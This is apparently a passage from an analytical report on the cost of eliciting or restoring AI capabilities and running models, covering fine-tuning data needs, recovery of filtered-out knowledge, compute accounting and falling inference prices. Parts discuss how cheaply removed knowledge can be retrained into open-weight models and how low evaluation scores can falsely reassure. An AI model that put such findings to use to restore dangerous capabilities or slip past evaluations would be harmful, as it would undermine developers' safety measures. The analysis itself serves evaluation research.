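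The change in EDL per example as the training set grows also helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. For elicitation, it falls from the start because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. For teaching, it can rise at first because some skills have many parts, and a model can't generalise until it has seen most of them. If a skill has 100 equally common parts, a model needs about 520 random examples on average to see every one.

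In experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of up to 14 billion parameters, Donoway and colleagues divided EDL by the number of parameters they trained. Training a small set of parameters began to do worse than training the whole model at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation, this threshold fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and a task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation.

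Other experiments show how small the change to a model can be. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). They used reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and training rewards good answers. Training on worked examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

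Changing only a few parameters can still be expensive. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers and a verifier to score them, and the expense of neither step depends on how many parameters change. EDL doesn't measure expense either, because it counts bits of information rather than the money spent to obtain them. A hundred examples from a public website may supply as much information as a hundred that a specialist spends a month writing.

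If a dangerous capability improved sharply in an evaluator's training run and EDL was small, others could probably elicit the capability with little data, so a low score before training would be falsely reassuring. A large EDL would suggest that the capability is harder to elicit. But evaluators can measure EDL only if they have suitable training data and can make the training work, so they can't use it to warn of a capability that nobody has managed to train.

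The result also depends on the training method. The theory so far covers only training on examples with known answers, and a task like a long break-in has no single right answer to score. EDL is also an average over all test inputs. If training saves one bit on 1% of inputs and nothing on the rest, the average gain is 0.01 bits per input, even if that 1% contains all the dangerous tasks.

### Restoring knowledge withheld from training

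Developers can remove text about a dangerous capability from the training data, to try to make sure that the model would have to be taught it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered models did about as well in medicine as models trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute, which is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown".

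That figure measures how much knowledge the model is missing, not what it would take to restore it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) found that further training brought a filtered model up to the medical performance of an unfiltered one, using less than 0.2% of the tokens used in the original training. *DETER* (2026) found that medical knowledge took more resources to restore when developers suppressed it during the original training than when they only filtered the data.

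Marosi and Antal studied this cost with harmless skills. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games but removed the training signal for every reply to check, which is about 7% of positions. The models still saw those moves but were not trained to predict them. When they restored the signal late in training, the models reached the target level with under 0.8% of the tokens that a new model of the same size would need. Restarting training also took some preparatory steps without examples of the skill, and counting those raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

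The models might have learned so quickly just because a trained model learns anything faster than a new one. To check, Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the correct replies according to a fixed rule. New models learned the scrambled version as easily as the real one, but the trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled version as the real one. Much of the speedup was therefore specific to the withheld skill, which the models had partly learned from the rest of the games.

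In a larger test, two 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text without any signal for the names of countries' capitals. Marosi and Antal restored that signal at several points in training. The table shows how many tokens the models then needed, as a share of what a new model needs.

| Training steps completed | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,793 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 8,192 | 11.0% | 12.3% |
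| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Starting from three earlier points, neither model reached the target within the experiment. The models learned nothing directly about capitals between one row of this table and the next, yet the training needed to add the skill fell by a factor of 8 in one model and 20 in the other. The target was a modest 20% probability on the right capital, while models that had the signal from the start ended at 33% and 39%.

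The amount of training needed to restore a model's knowledge of Rust, a programming language, depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of Rust documents from the training data of another model of the same size. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they returned the removed documents to the data, the model closed half of this gap within 9.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, of which about 21,000 were Rust. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, so the filtered model appears to have needed 98% less text. But the filter had let through 259,000 tokens of Rust, and if those are counted too, the filtered model had read 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had at the same accuracy.

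Working code took longer to recover than vocabulary. Before the filtered-out documents were added back, 18% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After both models had trained on 500 million more tokens, the figures were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one.

Marosi and Antal could predict the cost from how well a comparable model would do if given the withheld data. Once that model's performance was above the target level, each further gain of one logit cut the cost about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold for chemical formulas. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, as a rise from 60% to 80% roughly does. The filtered model's own score was nearly useless for predicting the cost. Among models that scored close to the minimum, comparing two models' own scores correctly predicted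 which would cost less to train 53% of the time, while using the comparable models' performance did so 85% of the time.

Two models could therefore both fail a dangerous-capability test completely and still differ greatly in how much it would cost to train them to pass. If the pattern holds, that cost also falls with each model generation while the score stays near zero. An evaluator would notice this only by training the model on the missing material. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and hardware can train them further.

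It is uncertain whether this holds for dangerous subjects. The 7-billion-parameter models had trained on at most about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models use, and the Rust result comes from a single model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models of nearly the same size resisted further training on 300 million tokens. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of those models' original training data. But it is more than 30 times the number of tokens that closed half of the Rust gap, so the subject probably matters as well as the amount of training.

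The missing data was also easy to obtain in these experiments. Text about Rust or capital cities is free and plentiful, so Marosi and Antal only had to stop filtering it out. Some of the knowledge behind a dangerous capability may be secret, scattered or never written down, in which case most of F would be the cost of obtaining it.

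## Can the cost be counted in computation instead of money?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own or rented chips has no list price to start from. The cost depends on how much computation the work takes and the price of the hardware.

Where a list price exists, it includes more than the cost of running the model. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, guesses that OpenAI's GPT models sell at a 50% gross margin and that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, sells close to cost. GPT-5.5's output price was 7.5 times Kimi's ($30 per million tokens against $4). If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 cost only 3.75 times as much to serve.

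Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the model. A provider can subsidise a launch or cut a price to match a rival. Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow supply, which would push up the price of tokens from large models. An evaluator who tracked only dollars would then record a capability getting more expensive, even though the number of operations needed to get it had not changed.

### Operations per token

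A model's parameters are numbers that it multiplies with its input. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations.

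Suppose this model runs the invented 35-turn conversation from earlier, reading 654,500 tokens in total and writing 10,500. If the server processes the whole history again at every turn, the formula gives about 43 quadrillion operations (a quadrillion is 10^15). A server with a cache keeps its intermediate results and processes only the 35,700 tokens of new input and the 10,500 tokens of output, so it needs about 3 quadrillion operations.

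The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more operations per token as the conversation gets longer. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, so Epoch AI's method gives about 2 million operations for each pair of a new and an earlier token when the model reads, and about 8 million when it writes. Writing takes more because the model works directly on a compressed history, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Attention takes about as many operations per output token as the parameters do with 8,000 tokens of context, and 16 times as many with 128,000.

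| Quadrillions of operations | With a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, reading | 2.3 | 41.9 |
| Parameters, writing | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, reading | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Attention, writing | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 5.8 | 60.0 |

Including attention nearly doubles the estimate for the cached run. Caching has a larger effect, cutting the total tenfold, but a token count doesn't show whether the server used a cache.

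### From operations to rent

Nvidia's B200 chip performs at most 9 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference* by SemiAnalysis, a research company that benchmarks AI hardware. At that speed, the cached run would take one chip 0.64 seconds.

In practice, chips run below their peak speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model of serving costs to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's core architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. From this, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips, close relatives of the B200, could generate 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That is about 5,600 tokens per second per chip, so the run's 10,500 output tokens would take 1.9 seconds of one chip's time.

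The table converts chip time into dollars at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour.

| Basis of the estimate | Chip time | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at the chip's peak speed | 0.64 seconds | 0.09 cents |
| Epoch AI's estimate for a busy rack | 1.9 seconds | 0.26 cents |
| Measured speed of a larger model on B200 chips | 41 seconds | 5.7 cents |
| Four chips rented by one user for ten minutes | 40 minutes | $3.33 |

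The third row uses a figure from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, in which a B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, generated 255 tokens per second while giving each user 75 per second. Epoch AI's estimate is for a different model and a slower service, so the two rows don't contradict each other. But the second row's figure is probably too low, because the conversation averages nearly 19,000 tokens, not 8,000, and because Epoch AI says its theoretical model overestimated the measured speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest systems.

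Epoch AI's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. At $4 per million output tokens, a chip generating 5,600 tokens per second would bring in about $80 an hour, not counting charges for input. If chips rent for about $5 an hour, the price of Kimi K2.6 would be well above cost at that speed. Either the provider's margin is large or its chips generate far fewer tokens than estimated, perhaps because they are often not fully used.

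The last row is the most relevant to someone who wants to run a model out of sight of any provider. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form, and a B200 holds 180 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least three chips even if only one person uses it. The ten minutes is an invented figure that includes the time the agent spends waiting for tests. Running many agents at once on the same chips would bring the cost per attempt down towards the other rows. Like a scaffold that is expensive to build, private hardware is therefore much cheaper per attempt for someone making thousands of attempts than for someone making one.

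Outsiders can't do this calculation for closed models because the developers don't disclose how many parameters are active. They can guess the size from the price, as Epoch AI does when it concludes that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. But such a guess depends on an assumed profit margin, so an operation count based on it only restates the price in another unit and can't show whether the price is inflated.

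### Why operations mislead for agents

Memory access, rather than arithmetic, often limits a chip's speed. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, and the chips are mostly busy calculating. When it writes, it produces tokens one after another, and for each step the chips must fetch the parameters and the stored history from memory, which can take most of their time.

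Nvidia's H200 chip has the same processor as the older H100, so it can't perform more operations per second, but its memory is larger and faster. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing, reports that the H200 generated up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The wait for the first token hardly changed, because it depends on how fast the chip reads the prompt, which is limited mainly by the processor.

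Agents have long histories, which makes memory more important. In the 35-turn run, the stored history takes about 31 kilobytes per token, and fetching it for every output token moves about 6 terabytes in total. With the B200's memory speed of 8 terabytes per second and Epoch AI's 30% efficiency, that takes 2.6 seconds, while the arithmetic takes about one second at 65% efficiency. Fetching the parameters would add to the memory time.

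Providers can reduce the memory traffic by doing more arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. The operations on rejected tokens are wasted, but the hardware reads the main model's parameters from memory less often. Epoch AI estimates that this raises overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding therefore lowers the cost of each useful token even though it takes more operations to produce.

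Context length has a similar effect. By the simple formula, a request with 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes 14 times as many operations as one with 8,000 input tokens and the same output length. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second for the short requests and 500 million for the long ones, a 40-fold difference.

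Chips also fetch the parameters once for all the users they are serving, so the hardware time per user depends on how many users there are. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, before any allowance for inefficiency, a rack with 100 users takes 918 milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of them, including 868 milliseconds spent fetching parameters. With 870 users, it takes about 1,300 milliseconds and writes six times as many tokens per second. Measured differences can be larger. In November 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs hardware benchmarks, published results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of these results. With 1,536 requests at once, a system wrote 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request. With five requests, the same kind of system wrote 804 tokens per second, or 161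 per request. The five requests were served much faster, but each token took about 60 times as much hardware time.

The speed that users want can also change which chip is better. A B300 can perform 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a B200. In SemiAnalysis' tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 produced 3% fewer tokens than the B200 when each user got 75 tokens per second, but 64% more at 100 per second, because the B200's output had fallen by more than half. The chips ran different software in the 75-token test, which may explain part of that result, but an operation count wouldn't reflect the effect of software either.

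The gap between operations and output is even larger across generations of hardware. A GB300 chip can perform two to three times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. But when 72 GB300 chips worked together in a rack, SemiAnalysis measured 65 times as much output per chip at that precision, in the comparison most favourable to the GB300. An evaluator who converted operations into chip-hours by assuming peak speed could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

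Agents also use computing resources for work that involves little or no arithmetic by the model. Near the end of the 35-turn conversation, its history takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. While a test suite runs, the server has to keep that history in the chips' fast memory, move it somewhere slower, or delete it and calculate it again later. SemiAnalysis describes how servers move histories between kinds of memory and send each conversation to the machine that already holds its history. The tools run on ordinary processors. *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre (EPCC) and its partners, therefore separates the time an agent spends on model computation from the time it waits for tools.

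*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which is meant to deal with the hardware part of this problem. The index compares chips by how well they run models, taking into account memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Scores are in GB300 equivalents, so a chip that scores 0.5 would do half as much of this work as a GB300.

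In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other removes it and leaves a 1.8-fold increase in the agent work that chips can do per unit of 8-bit computing capacity. An evaluator who assumed that an agent run always needs the same amount of computing capacity would have underestimated the growth in possible runs by that factor.

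The size of this gap depends on the method. In May, Epoch AI had modelled capacity to run Kimi K2.6 as growing 3.4-fold a year, as fast as computing capacity, even for long requests. The index produces a different result for agents, which depends partly on how it weights memory and communication. It also rates hardware rather than tasks, so to find the cost of a capability, an evaluator would still have to measure how long the agent's runs occupy the chips and how often they succeed.

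### Compute-equivalent gain

Computation can also serve as a common unit for improvements made after training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the model by the same amount.

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, an evaluator needs to know how scores rise with training compute. Suppose a family of models scores 40% with 10^24 operations of training, 50% with 10^25 and 60% with 10^26. If a new scaffold raises the first model's score from 40% to 50%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. If it raises the score only to 45%, the gain is about 3. The gains of five to twenty times that AISI cites for elicitation techniques are compute-equivalent gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a gain of about 10 for moving from ordinary to reasoning models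 on three sets of science and mathematics questions.

The measure made it possible to compare a better prompt with a web browser or a round of extra training. But the result depends on how much training helps with the task. If each tenfold increase in training added only two points instead of ten, the same ten-point improvement would be equivalent to 100,000 times as much training instead of ten times as much. Some improvements have no equivalent in training. For example, a web browser lets a model look up what happened after its training ended, which it couldn't have learned from any amount of training before then.

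Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out what the improvement costs to use. A scaffold that uses 100 times as many tokens gets the same rating as a free change to the prompt if both raise the score equally. For a dangerous capability, the measure can show that a model is more capable than its score without the improvement suggests, but not whether many people could afford to use the improvement.

### Trading training for test-time compute

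MIRI's analysis, which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote as a fellow in its technical governance programme, estimates that missing cost. It examines whether developers could get around proposed limits on training compute by using more test-time compute. According to the analysis, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as many tokens to perform as well.

Ruiloba Portilla took benchmark results from Artificial Analysis and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He grouped the models into bands of training compute, each spanning about a factor of three, and divided the results in each band into ranges by the number of tokens used. He then averaged the ten best scores in each range to get one curve of score against tokens per band. From each curve, he read off the number of tokens at which the score reached 70% on GPQA Diamond,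 a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole set, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The ratio is about 14 (10^1.16), well below the published 25 (10^1.4). Both ratios fall within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson earlier estimated for a tenfold reduction in training computation. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, the models trained with less computation needed about ten times as many tokens.

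The data can't support a precise rate. Each curve joins results from different models, so the models that used more tokens may also have been newer or better trained for reasoning. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the main figure comes from one score on one benchmark.

The rate also counts tokens, and each token takes less computation to produce with a smaller model. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with a tenth of the compute should have about a third as many parameters, so each of its tokens would take about a third of the operations. Using 14 times as many tokens would then take 4.6 times as many operations, and using 25 times as many would take eight times. Real models don't always follow the rule. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters.

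Training a model less and letting it use more tokens can reduce total computation for someone who needs few answers, even at 25 times the tokens. If each GPQA question ran once, the token counts above come to about 560 tokens per question for the models with more training and 8,100 for those with less. Suppose both kinds of model take 64 billion operations per token, as Kimi K2.6 does excluding attention. Training the weaker model then saves 9 × 10^24 operations, and each question takes an extra 5 × 10^14 operations, so the saving would last for about 19 billion questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number, but a small group with one target would not.

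How well test-time compute replaces training depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Larger models tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. These results suggest that test-time compute replaces training least effectively on hard, long tasks, although the analysis concludes the opposite. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on a hard task, it needs many more of them to catch up with a large one. Each comparison used only two models and two effort settings.

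At some point the exchange rate stops applying. In MIRI's data, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training reached higher scores. If a model levels off at 50%, using more tokens in a single run won't get it to 70%, which would take a better model or a better setup. More training also has limits, because even a well-trained model needs some minimum number of tokens to solve a problem.

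The analysis did not cover repeated attempts, which could succeed even where performance in single runs plateaus. A small model that solves a task in 1% of independent runs can match a large model that always solves it by making about 100 attempts for each one the large model makes, provided a verifier can recognise a success. Repeated attempts don't help if the small model never succeeds.

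## How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

The cost of a capability changes whenever a developer releases a new model or a provider changes its prices. Estimates of how fast it falls range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers have tracked different things.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching set scores on six benchmarks had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Later studies also counted how many tokens the models used. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the methods of official inflation statistics and found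 a much slower decline.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of models that reach a given score | About 2022–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, for a given score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
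| Zhu | Price per token, for a given capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu | Price per token of the same model | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.07-fold (7%) |
| Zhu | Price per completed task, for a given capability | April 2025–July 2026 | Not established |

### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and Bye summarise a study of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The study compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget. This cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

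The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 reached that score for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, much steeper than the average. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but o3 didn't come out until April. They almost certainly mean the smaller o3-mini, which was released on 31 January and is listed in Zhu's price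 records from February 2025.

The final cost in the comparison probably reflects a price cut. On 9 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. By 30 July, according to the software developer Willison (2026), OpenAI had cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20. At the original price, 0.04 cents would buy at most 67 output tokens, which is very little for a hard science question. Without the cut, the cost would have fallen about 145-fold.

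OpenAI said that more efficient software had reduced its serving costs by 20%, far less than the 80% price cut. Unless it made other savings too, it must have accepted a lower margin or a loss. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies. Customers still pay the subsidised price, including those who want to misuse the model. But the provider can raise that price again, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips gets no subsidy.

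Gundlach and colleagues used a regression instead of tracking the cheapest model at each score. They combined archived prices with records of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks, then fitted

log(cost) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

where c shows how fast the cost of running the benchmark changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The last column of the table includes those models.

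| Benchmark | Annual fall | 90% interval | Annual fall with all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME mathematics papers | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

These intervals are so wide that the results barely conflict with a 13-fold average. The rate also depends on the score. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost fell 31-fold a year among models in the top band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band.

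To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, the team looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. For a given score, the cost of running them fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics papers. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing that out leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year, which the team attributes to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and training small models to imitate larger ones.

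That threefold figure holds only for the models that improved on score or cost. Across all open-weight models, the cost on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than falling hardware costs alone would predict. So algorithms reduced the cost for buyers who chose the best new models, but the average open-weight model shows no clear gain on this benchmark.

### What happens to other buyers

Many buyers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model. They may stay with one they know, or pay more for a better one. This invented market shows how much that matters:

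| | Score | Cost per task, year 1 | Cost per task, year 2 | Share of tasks, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | $1.00 | $0.93 | 20% |
| Model Q | 50% | not yet released | $0.10 | 20% |
| Model R | 75% | not yet released | $1.50 | 60% |

The cost of reaching 50% falls tenfold because model Q comes out. A buyer who stays with model P saves 7%. Average spending per task rises 11%, to $1.11, because most buyers have moved to model R and get better results for the money.

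Official price indexes often follow the same product from month to month. Zhu calculated such an index for language models and found that it fell only 7% a year, because providers seldom change the price of an existing model. This index misses nearly all the improvement, which comes from new models.

Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality. Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores, then used a regression to find how price varies with capability and how the price of a given capability level changes each month. The index fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over this period, so the whole fall came from models becoming more capable at about the same price. According to Zhu, an OECD index that covers more kinds of AI fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 2.4-fold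 a year.

The hedonic index fell in steps as new models arrived. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. By contrast, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, follows the cheapest models and estimates that a given level of capability became about 30 times cheaper in the year to August 2026.

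Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, so it reflects what providers offer rather than what buyers choose. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu also weighted prices by the number of tokens used. With this weighting, the price of a given capability fell more than 20-fold a year, compared with 7-fold for the same models without it. This suggests that buyers favoured better value, but the usage data cover only one marketplace's customers in one year.

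The choice of model explains only part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and the 13-fold figure. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Much of the remaining difference may come from measuring the price per token rather than the cost per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach a score of roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much. GPT-5.2's tokens were therefore nearly three times as expensive, so a buyer comparing prices per token would have thought the newer model was worse value.

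A quality-adjusted price per completed task would avoid this problem, but whether that price fell can't be determined from Zhu's data. The longest of the three series shows a rise, but its interval runs from a 46% fall to a fourfold rise. The token counts behind it come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the 13-fold study, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

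The first version of Zhu's paper reported a per-task result, which the November 2026 version withdraws. The first version also reported a faster fall in the price per token, because it included data from August 2026, when the source of the price data changed. The median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

### A cheaper score and a more expensive answer

*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) measured both kinds of cost on the same test. It gave 73 models 50 analog-circuit questions written by the electrical engineer Behzad Razavi. Each model answered every question three times at its highest reasoning setting, and another model graded the answers. The table shows the cost of all 150 answers from the cheapest model that reached each score. The annual rates extend the observed fall to a full year.

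| Score | Cheapest when first reached | Cheapest in November 2026 | Fall | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.22 | 11-fold | 14-fold |
| 70% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.93 | 2.6-fold | 3-fold |
| 80% | $19.27 (February 2026) | $2.73 | 7.1-fold | 14-fold |
| 90% | $79.33 (June 2026) | $4.77 | 17-fold | 900-fold |

A correct answer, however, became only a little cheaper. Zhang and colleagues compared models from before 2026 with models released since July, using only questions that both groups had answered perfectly at least once. The median cost of a perfect answer fell from 5.2 cents with the older models to 3.9 cents with the recent ones. Within each question, though, a perfect answer became more expensive, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

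The overall median cost fell even though the cost rose within each question. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cheaper models now answering correctly. That alone doesn't explain how both can be true, so the mix of questions among the correct answers may also have changed.

The 17-fold fall is easier to reconcile with the rising cost within each question, because the two measures cover different models. The 17-fold fall compares the cheapest model that reached 90% in June with the cheapest that did so in November. The cost within each question includes every model that answered correctly, and many recent models write very long answers. Buyers saved a lot if they switched to the cheapest adequate model, but could pay more for the same answer if they picked a typical recent one. The estimates of 13-fold and 1.7-fold a year differ partly for the same reason.

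The annual rates in the table also depend heavily on the chosen score. The falls at 60% and 70% start from the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but one is more than four times as large as the other. The 900-fold annual rate at 90% is based on only five months, and the cost would have to keep falling at the same speed for the rest of the year to reach it.

All the costs use list prices from 10 November 2026, even for models released much earlier. The falls therefore come entirely from switching models, not from earlier price cuts on existing ones. Some models might have reached the same scores for less at lower reasoning settings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test those settings.

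### The rising cost of the best results

The newest capabilities may be getting more expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best-scoring model of the day on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, though each trend is based on only five to seven models. When they controlled for cost, scores improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but the difference was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

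In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the same was true of agents. He used a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, with hours measured by how long a human expert would take to do the work. If a $20 budget gives a two-hour horizon, the hourly cost is $10.

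Each agent has a budget at which its hourly cost is lowest. At that budget, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, the agents cost much more. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Because o3 succeeds on only half of tasks that long, an hour of its successful work would cost about $700.

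Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, a forecast based on time horizons gives the date when an agent can first do a task, but most buyers will have to wait longer to afford it.

Ord's figures have several weaknesses, some of which he points out. The chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of the older o1, which could make the estimates several times too high. Those models have the highest hourly costs, so they strongly influence the trend.

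Dividing by the time horizon may also exaggerate the cost. If the chart shows a spending limit per task, most tasks cost less than the limit. Suppose an agent usually spends $3 on a two-hour task, but its horizon reaches two hours only with a limit of $20, because some longer tasks need that much. Ord's method would give $10 an hour, while a typical two-hour task costs $1.50 an hour.

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied, mainly to a related post in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making longer outputs useful. Longer outputs add to the cost of every run, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Denain accepts much of this but doubts that the extra running cost lasts. He points out that Ord's analysis of agents included only models that were among the best at release, so it can't show how quickly later models match them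 at lower cost.

Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 13-fold a year, it would cost about $3,800 and then $300. If the annual rate slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, the task would cost about $1,300 after one year and $140 after two.

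The newest results can therefore become more expensive while older ones become cheaper. Suppose the best agent's hourly cost doubles each year, while the cost of matching any earlier agent falls tenfold. Each new capability would cost more at first than the one before, but within about four months it would cost less than the previous one originally did. Denain expects the decline in cost to slow eventually, because a very small model may never have strong general abilities. He also says that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable outside benchmarks.

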